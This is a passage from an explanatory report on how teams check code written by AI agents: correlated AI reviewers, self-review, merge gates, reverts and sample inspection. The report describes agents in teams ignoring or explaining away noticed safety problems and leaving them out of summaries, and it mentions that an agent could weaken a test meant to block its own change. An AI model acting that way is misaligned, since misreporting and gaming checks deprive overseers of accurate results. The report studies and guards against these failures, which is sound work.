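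The full method also estimates how common faults are, and it estimates each reviewer's error rate separately for sound and faulty changes. These estimates can also overturn a majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* where two of three annotators choose the rarer of two labels, but that label has only an 11% chance of being right.

The method assumes that reviewers' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that most ways of combining AI judges make this assumption, and proposes modelling the dependence instead. In the example above, B and C agree on 58 of the 100 changes. If they run on similar models and their errors have a correlation of about 0.2, they agree on 66. A also agrees with each of them on 66, so the method estimates the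 same accuracy, 78%, for all three. It then gives their votes equal weight, which is the same as a majority vote.

If B and C are copies of one model and always agree, the result is worse. The method then estimates their accuracy at 100% and A's at only 66%. On the 34 changes where A disagrees with B and C, the team would follow B and C, although A is right on 27 of them.

In Kohli's results, the method helped little with real models. On the main dataset it was right on 70.7% of the questions, slightly below the 72.0% for a simple majority vote. At best, it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

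A team can measure shared errors by giving its reviewers changes with known faults. About 200 changes would be enough to distinguish a joint miss rate of 4% from one of 12%. Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that takes less work because it needs no known answers. For change A, the repair to the message queue, the team could ask each reviewer separately whether the queue always delivers a message exactly once, and whether it can ever fail to. Answering yes to both is a contradiction, so two reviewers who do it must share an error. In the study's tests of models' written answers, contradictions like this exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and models. They missed the rest because the models' answers were wrong but consistent.

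### How well AI reviewers judge patches

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) measured how well an AI reviewer can judge code without running it. The reviewer compared an agent's patch with a repair known to be correct and decided whether the two would get the same test results. Half of the 200 patches were correct, so guessing would score 50%. A simple measure of text similarity between the patch and the repair scored 73%.

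| What the reviewer could do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the problem and the two patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also read the full files that the patches edit | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explore the whole code base | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explore it and fill in a structured argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

In the structured argument, the reviewer must state what each patch does, trace each test through the code and only then reach a conclusion. In one case, two patches for the web library Django both seemed to print a year as two digits. One of them called `format()`, which looks like a standard Python function. The reviewer traced the call and found that Django had its own `format()`, which would crash when given a plain number. The weaker model did better with this procedure than the stronger one did without it. Opus 4.5's remaining mistakes on the 200 patches included guessing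 what a library function does from its name, and noticing a real difference but dismissing it as unimportant.

On 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, the structured argument raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but took almost three times as many steps. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The model recognised 93.0% of the equivalent pairs, up from 78.0%, but only 82.9% of the pairs that behaved differently, up from 78.6%. A gate would therefore reject fewer sound changes but let through nearly as many faulty ones as before. The remaining mistakes included guessing a library function's behaviour from its name, and noticing a real difference but dismissing it as unimportant.

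These models are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But the reviewer had a correct repair to compare with, which isn't available for an ordinary change. Meta's AI judge passed 61% of unacceptable repairs.

### Agents that review their own work

An agent that reviews its own change starts the review with the same misunderstanding that led to the fault. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, an agent based on a small open-weight model solved 189 of 500 programming issues with one attempt at each. With repeated self-review, it took 4.6 times as many steps and solved 184. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews left the code unchanged.

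A different procedure solved 264 issues and took fewer steps than self-review. The agent wrote a test to reproduce the problem and, like the ADAPT agent, ran it with and without the patch. It also tried repairs in different places and with different approaches, so the better check does not explain the whole gain. Simply making eight attempts at each issue solved 234.

Running tests doesn't solve the problem if an agent's tests repeat its misunderstanding. When researchers ran one agent's tests on a fixed collection of right and wrong repairs, only 27% of the repairs that passed were right. Training the agent to write tests that better distinguish right repairs from wrong ones raised this to 42%.

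Self-review is nevertheless common. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to benefit from a finding that review is a problem.

In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying these flags removes false failures, but it can't reveal faults the AI reviewer missed. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, so most have no direct measure of how many faults their reviewers let through.

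### Responsibility in a team of agents

Adding agents can also reduce the amount of checking, because each one may leave it to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

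Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results when working alone are therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies will behave.

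An AI annotator read the transcripts to find out what the agents had done. In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or attempt a repair when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less of it for the recommender. The agents mostly did their assigned parts and treated problems elsewhere as someone else's job, which is usually sensible but leaves nobody checking the whole program.

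Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to edit any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

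These tasks measured a choice between two goals, so they don't show how many ordinary bugs a team would miss. But the same gap in responsibility exists when each agent tests only its own part of a code base. A team can close it by making one agent responsible for running the complete program and letting that agent block a merge.

That agent should read the raw test results instead of relying on other agents' summaries. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams were more likely than a single agent to ignore or explain away a problem they had noticed, and a summary from such an agent could leave the problem out.

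### Which differences between checkers matter most

These studies used different tasks and measures, so they support only a rough ranking. Changing only the prompt helps least. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the question left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Changing the model helps more, but two models from different developers still share many errors.

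Differences in method and information probably help most. A test that runs the code can expose a crash that every reader overlooks, and a reviewer with access to the original bug report can notice that a repair solves the wrong problem. Even a fairly weak check can be valuable if it fails in different places. Suppose a team has one AI reviewer that misses 20% of faults and wants to add another check:

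| Added check | Faults it misses | Correlation with the reviewer | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from the same model family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Reviewer from a different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Test that runs the code | 30% | 0 | 6.0% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the first two correlations, but the zero is an assumption. The test loses its advantage over the second reviewer if its correlation with the first reviewer exceeds about 0.12. That could easily happen if whoever wrote the test had seen the change and copied its assumptions. For change A, it would be better to have another agent write the test from the bug report, without seeing the repair.

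## Should a gate block every change, or let changes in and repair later?

Even a good check keeps a fault out of the main branch only if its result arrives before the change merges. Suppose change D is otherwise ready to merge but will fail the queue tests, which take an hour. One team holds D for the hour and then rejects it. Another merges D immediately and sends an agent to repair the queue when the tests fail. A third merges D, runs the tests afterwards and has CI *revert* the change (automatically undo its edit) when they fail.

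### Blocking without a queue

The main reason to block is that everyone copies the main branch. Once D has merged, every agent that starts from the new version sees a failing queue test it did not cause and may spend time investigating it.

At Base Power, a home battery company with about 100 people, the busiest engineers each use agents to submit more than 200 changes a week. Reis explains in *Merge, Don't Queue* that nobody can review that many thoroughly, so the company relies more on tests. It now runs its long end-to-end tests before each merge, while most teams run such tests nightly or before a release. Agents also write the tests, and an agent could weaken a test meant to block its own change, so people there still look at edits to tests.

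The long tests made an ordinary merge queue very slow. A small billing change could wait behind a firmware change's hardware tests and then have to start again because the firmware change failed. Reis's solution uses each change's *footprint*, the set of tests and program parts that the change can affect. A service records the footprint of every merge. When a change passes its tests, the service compares the change's footprint with those of every change merged since its author copied the main branch and every change still in testing. If none overlap, the change merges within seconds without another test run. Otherwise, it joins the queue.

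This still counts as blocking, because every change has passed its tests and a second run would only repeat them on the same inputs. As with Mergify's similar option for changes in separate scopes, it is safe only if the footprints are complete.

Reis reports that 40% of merges now skip the second run and that the median time to reach the main branch has fallen about tenfold. He expects tighter footprints to raise the 40% to more than 70%. A higher volume of merges lowers this share. If each intervening merge has a 2% chance of overlapping, a change that is 30 merges behind can skip the second run 55% of the time, but one that is 350 merges behind, as it would be after half an hour at Anthropic, almost never can.

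### Merging first

An OpenAI team took nearly the opposite approach when it built an internal product entirely with Codex. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes about 1,500 merged changes and a million lines of code over five months. The repository has very few blocking gates, human review is optional, and the team often reruns a flaky test later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the policy would be irresponsible in a team with low throughput.

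However, 1,500 changes in five months is only about ten a day, which a merge queue could test one at a time. The team was short of human attention, so the example supports dropping compulsory human review more than dropping tests. The team also kept some automatic rules, such as limits on which parts of the code may depend on which others.

Repairing later also took a lot of work. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. Agents now do this on a schedule, submitting small repairs that a person can usually review in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the design of such a code base will stay coherent over several years.

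Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested the idea at much higher volume. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes hundreds of agents that spent a week building a web browser and made about 1,000 commits an hour at the peak. When Lin required every commit to be completely correct, a single typo could stop the whole project. Agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way, much as the sixteen agents did with the Linux kernel bug. Once Lin allowed some errors, other agents soon fixed them. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady but gives no figure.

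Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that Cursor also removed an "integrator" agent for quality control because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. But Lin concludes that such a system still needs a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly copies the code and repairs it before release. The gate then applies to each release instead of each change. This approach suited Cursor's experimental browser, which Cursor never intended outsiders to use and which agents could keep working on while the code was broken.

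### How much evidence justifies a revert

Google tests changes before they merge but leaves many tests until afterwards. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy et al., 2024) explains that extra machines stop helping once changes arrive faster than the slowest test can finish. If that test takes 15 minutes and 500 changes arrive an hour, a queue that tests one batch at a time needs batches of 125. If 2% of changes are faulty, only 8% of those batches pass.

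When a test fails on the main branch, Google uses a Bayesian search to find the change that caused the failure. The search identifies the right change for 99.54% of failing tests, but only 77.37% of the changes it identifies actually caused a failure. Reverting every identified change would mean 20 to 130 wrong reverts a day.

The two percentages differ because one faulty change can break many tests. Suppose 10,000 tests fail and the search traces 9,950 of them to the right change. Those 9,950 failures might come from only 170 faulty changes, while the other 50 could each be wrongly traced to a different sound change. The search would then have flagged 220 changes, of which 170, or 77%, are faulty.

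This also suggests a simple rule: trust the search more when it traces many failing tests to the same change. Google used to require at least ten. SafeRevert uses other information too, including how flaky the tests have been, how many changes could have caused the failures and how large the blamed change is. A model made of many small decision trees combines this information into a score. Henderson and colleagues trained and tuned the model on about three months of blamed changes, then compared it with the old rule on the following two weeks.

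| Rule | Real culprits reverted | Reverts that were wrong | Wrong reverts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten tests blame the change | 26.3% | 1.5% | 0.86 |
| SafeRevert | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.6 |

The history of flaky results helped most. The comparison used stored data, which may include details that would have arrived too late for a real decision. Even with that possible advantage, people would have had to handle 44% of the culprits.

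Google considers a revert safe if the change is more than 99% likely to be the culprit. To see what that implies, let *W* be the harm from a wrong revert and *L* the harm from leaving a faulty change in place until a person deals with it. If the change is faulty with probability *p*, reverting is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *L*)

A 99% threshold therefore implies that a wrong revert is 99 times as harmful as a missed one. Google has reasons to set it that high. The author of a wrongly reverted change has to investigate tests that belong to other teams. The search also blames changes to core libraries more often, and the authors of those libraries opted out of earlier systems that made too many mistakes. If an agent wrote the change and can resubmit it without help, *W* is probably much lower. Even if *W* were only four times *L*, the threshold would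 be 80%, still above the 77% accuracy of reverting every blamed change.

### When blocking costs less

A rough cost model can compare these policies. Suppose a team merges *n* changes a day, and blocking costs *d* minutes of lost work per change, including time spent on false failures. Without the gate, a share *p* of changes brings in a fault that the gate would have caught. Each such fault takes *r* minutes to repair and disrupts *k* later changes before the repair, at *w* minutes each. Faults that pass the gate anyway do the same harm under either policy, so they drop out of the comparison. Blocking costs less when

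*nd* < *np*(*r* + *kw*)

If *d* = 6, *p* = 2%, *r* = 30 and *w* = 10, the two sides are equal when *k* = 27, so blocking is better if a fault typically disrupts more than 27 later changes. *k* can be estimated as the number of merges per hour, times the share of them that the fault affects, times the hours until someone repairs it.

| Merges per hour | Share affected | Hours until repair | Later changes disrupted | Cost of repairing later, per change | Cheaper policy |
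|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 4 | 1.4 minutes | Repair later |
| 20 | 50% | 1 | 10 | 2.6 minutes | Repair later |
| 20 | 50% | 8 | 80 | 16.6 minutes | Block |
| 700 | 1% | 1 | 7 | 2.0 minutes | Repair later |
| 700 | 1% | 8 | 56 | 11.8 minutes | Block |
| 700 | 100% | ¼ | 175 | 35.6 minutes | Block |

The daily volume *n* is on both sides and cancels out. Volume still matters indirectly, because with more merges per hour, more work builds on a fault before anyone finds it. High throughput alone is therefore a reason to block, unless it also slows the queue. The case for repairing later depends on agents making *r* and *w* small, and on finding faults quickly.

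CircleCI (2026) reports that a typical team takes 72 minutes to get a broken main branch passing again. If the breakage affects everyone and the team merges about 22 changes an hour, it disrupts 27 changes in that time. With the same values for *d* and *r*, blocking is the better choice whenever more than 20% of changes are faulty, even if nobody builds on the faulty ones.

A team can apply the formula to each check separately. Compiling is quick, and code that doesn't compile stops everyone, so a compile failure should block the merge. A three-hour test of one rarely used feature delays each change far more and protects far fewer people, so it can usually run after the merge. Google's split between pre-merge and post-merge tests roughly follows this logic.

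### Changes that nobody can undo

The model assumes that a repair puts everything back as it was, but some faults do lasting harm. If a change deletes customer records, reverting it restores the code but not the records. If a change starts saving data in a new format, the old code may be unable to read data saved before the revert. An attacker can exploit a security hole even if it exists for only an hour.

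For changes like these, the expected loss from repairing later also includes the chance of lasting harm multiplied by its size. Suppose one in 10,000 changes to the code that controls access to customer data would cause damage equivalent to 10,000 hours of work. That averages one hour of damage per change, so even a 30-minute gate is worthwhile.

When a fault can do harm only after release, the gate can check changes before release instead of before the merge, as with Cursor's green branch. But the gate should catch a password before it merges into a public repository, because anyone can copy it from then on. The gate should also block changes to the tests, the CI settings or the revert system until they pass. A fault in one of these makes other faults harder to find, which raises *k* for everything that merges later.

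### Results at companies that merged more

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged changes with AI. Ten months later, the company had nearly reached that target, and neither the share of changes reverted nor the rate of fixes after merging had risen. The added changes were larger than before, and a greater proportion were features and bug fixes, so the developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

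LeadDev reports a similar result from a University of Chicago study of Cursor's agent. Companies that made the agent their default merged 39% more changes, with no significant rise in short-term reverts. The study compared only 24 companies using the agent with eight that weren't.

CircleCI's figures for main branches have also improved, though the company sells CI services and describes only its own customers. The share of successful main-branch runs rose from 70.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 76.7% in the second, still below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in the company's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports a further recovery, based on more than 22 million runs from August. But work on separate branches had grown by 40% since the first quarter, compared with 17% on main branches, so customers were starting much more work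 than they were finishing.

Human review is one likely reason. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a Harvard working paper, compares 718 companies before and after they adopted AI tools. In the August version, coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but the number of finished tasks rose by at most 12%, and perhaps not at all. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and asked for revisions more often.

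Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the larger effects in the paper's November update. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. A few days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to more code by approving it without reading it properly. He withdrew that claim after seeing these results. He also notes that the paper has no data on outages.

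At the company in He and colleagues' study, by contrast, each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review. The companies in the Harvard data may also be more careful than most, since they pay for an analytics service.

Public repositories look more like He's company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For other changes, the figure was 46%. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% to under 30%.

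Agents may not be the direct cause of looser reviews. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their repositories. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in repositories with no agent activity. Developers who worked alongside agents tested slightly more.

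None of these studies assigned teams to either block changes or repair them later, so we can't tell from them which policy works better. They do show that a company can merge many more changes without a visible rise in reverts.

### What a revert rate leaves out

A fault counts towards the revert rate only if someone notices it and reverts the change. The rate is therefore the share of changes that are faulty, times the share of those faults that people notice in time, times the share of noticed faults that they fix by reverting.

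Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, and people notice half of the faults and revert every change in which they notice one. The revert rate is 2%. If the faulty share rises to 6% but people notice only a third of the faults, the revert rate is still 2%, while the share of changes with an unnoticed fault doubles from 2% to 4%. Reviewers could plausibly notice a smaller share of faults when each has twice as many changes to read. The revert rate also misses faults that people notice but fix without reverting the change. The study by He and colleagues partly covers these because it also counted fixes made after merging, but neither of its measures can count a fault that nobody has found.

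Teams also become less willing to revert a change as more work builds on it, so the revert rate may be most likely to miss faults in the code that other work depends on most. Some problems never lead to a revert, such as three working functions that do the same job and all have to be maintained. An automatic revert system can also raise the rate, either by finding faults sooner or by wrongly removing sound changes. A flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden wave of obvious breakages, but weak evidence about faults that take months to appear.

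### What is left for people

Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running database queries, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, writes that most of the new ones probably came from short prompts to coding agents. One account opened twelve pull requests in under three hours. Creating a change had become much less work than reviewing it, and on some days CI jobs waited more than seven hours to start.

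The maintainers mainly limited what came in:

- Contributors without write access can have only three changes ready for review at a time, so they have to choose the ones that matter most.
- The project declines changes from agents that work without meaningful human oversight.
- Maintainers close changes sooner when the author ignores comments or pastes in an agent's reply.
- Tests run on the contributor's own CI allowance, which cut the wait from hours to minutes.

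Little's law, a formula from 1961, explains why the limit on open changes helps. In a stable system, the average time a change stays open equals the number of open changes divided by the number finished per day. If reviewers finish 10 changes a day and 500 are open, a change takes 50 days on average. With 100 open, it would take 10 days at the same review rate. DataFusion's number of open changes was still climbing in December, so the limits have at best slowed its growth.

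Lamb describes problems that tests would probably miss. In one case, different contributors kept submitting patches for particular kinds of nested query, and each patch made other queries return wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began a general design. In another, a change of more than 1,200 lines shrank to 191 after review, which made its effect much easier to see. Lamb finds that AI-written code is often "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. He also warns that maintainers increasingly approve changes just because an agent approved them.

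This kind of review needs people who know the system. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's updated data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. A company can't quickly hire more reviewers like that. If a careful review takes 15 minutes and a person can review for four hours a day, each reviewer handles 16 changes a day. At 17,000 merges a day, a company would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers to read everything.

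### How many changes to inspect

A team that can't read every change can inspect a random sample of merged changes to estimate how many faults get through. It should draw the sample after the merges, so that no author or agent knows in advance which changes someone will read.

If a share *f* of changes is faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no faulty change is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and it is lower for any higher *f*. A team that checks 300 changes and finds no faults can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

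Setting (1 − *f*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*). When the fault rate *f* is small, this is close to 3/*f*, so a clean sample of *n* changes shows with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Fault rate to rule out | Changes to inspect, with no faults found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of changes, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. Inspecting 300 changes takes one person about 19 days, whether the company merged 17,000 or a million. But a 1% limit is fairly loose when there are 17,000 changes a day, since it allows up to 170 faulty ones daily. The limit rises to about 1.6% if the sample contains one fault and 2.6% if it contains three.

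These figures assume reviewers notice every fault. If they catch only 70%, a clean sample of 300 puts an upper limit of 1% on the rate of faults they would catch, so the true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

A random sample of this size nearly always misses rare severe faults. Suppose one change in 10,000 exposes customer data. A sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. At 17,000 merges a day, a company that inspected 300 every day would find such a fault about once in 33 days, and about 57 such changes would have merged by then.

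Sampling risky changes more heavily lets a team inspect more of the code that contains severe faults. Suppose 850 of the 17,000 daily changes affect payments, permissions or stored data, and 80% of the severe faults are in that group. If the team inspects 200 of the 850 and 100 of the rest, it will see the changes containing about 19% of the severe faults, compared with 1.8% for a random sample of 300. The team could also require a person to approve all 850 before they merge, but that would take 53 reviewers.

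The gain depends on choosing the right group. The 850 changes are 5% of all changes, so if they contained only 5% of the severe faults, the team would do no better than with a plain random sample. If they contained none, the team would do about three times worse.

The 100 ordinary changes still need to be chosen at random, because they are the only check on whether the team has judged the risks correctly. After one clean day, the team can put the fault rate among ordinary changes below about 3%, and after five clean days, below about 0.6%. If a severe fault turns up in the sample, for example in a logging tool that nobody thought could expose customer data, the team should start treating changes to that tool as risky too.
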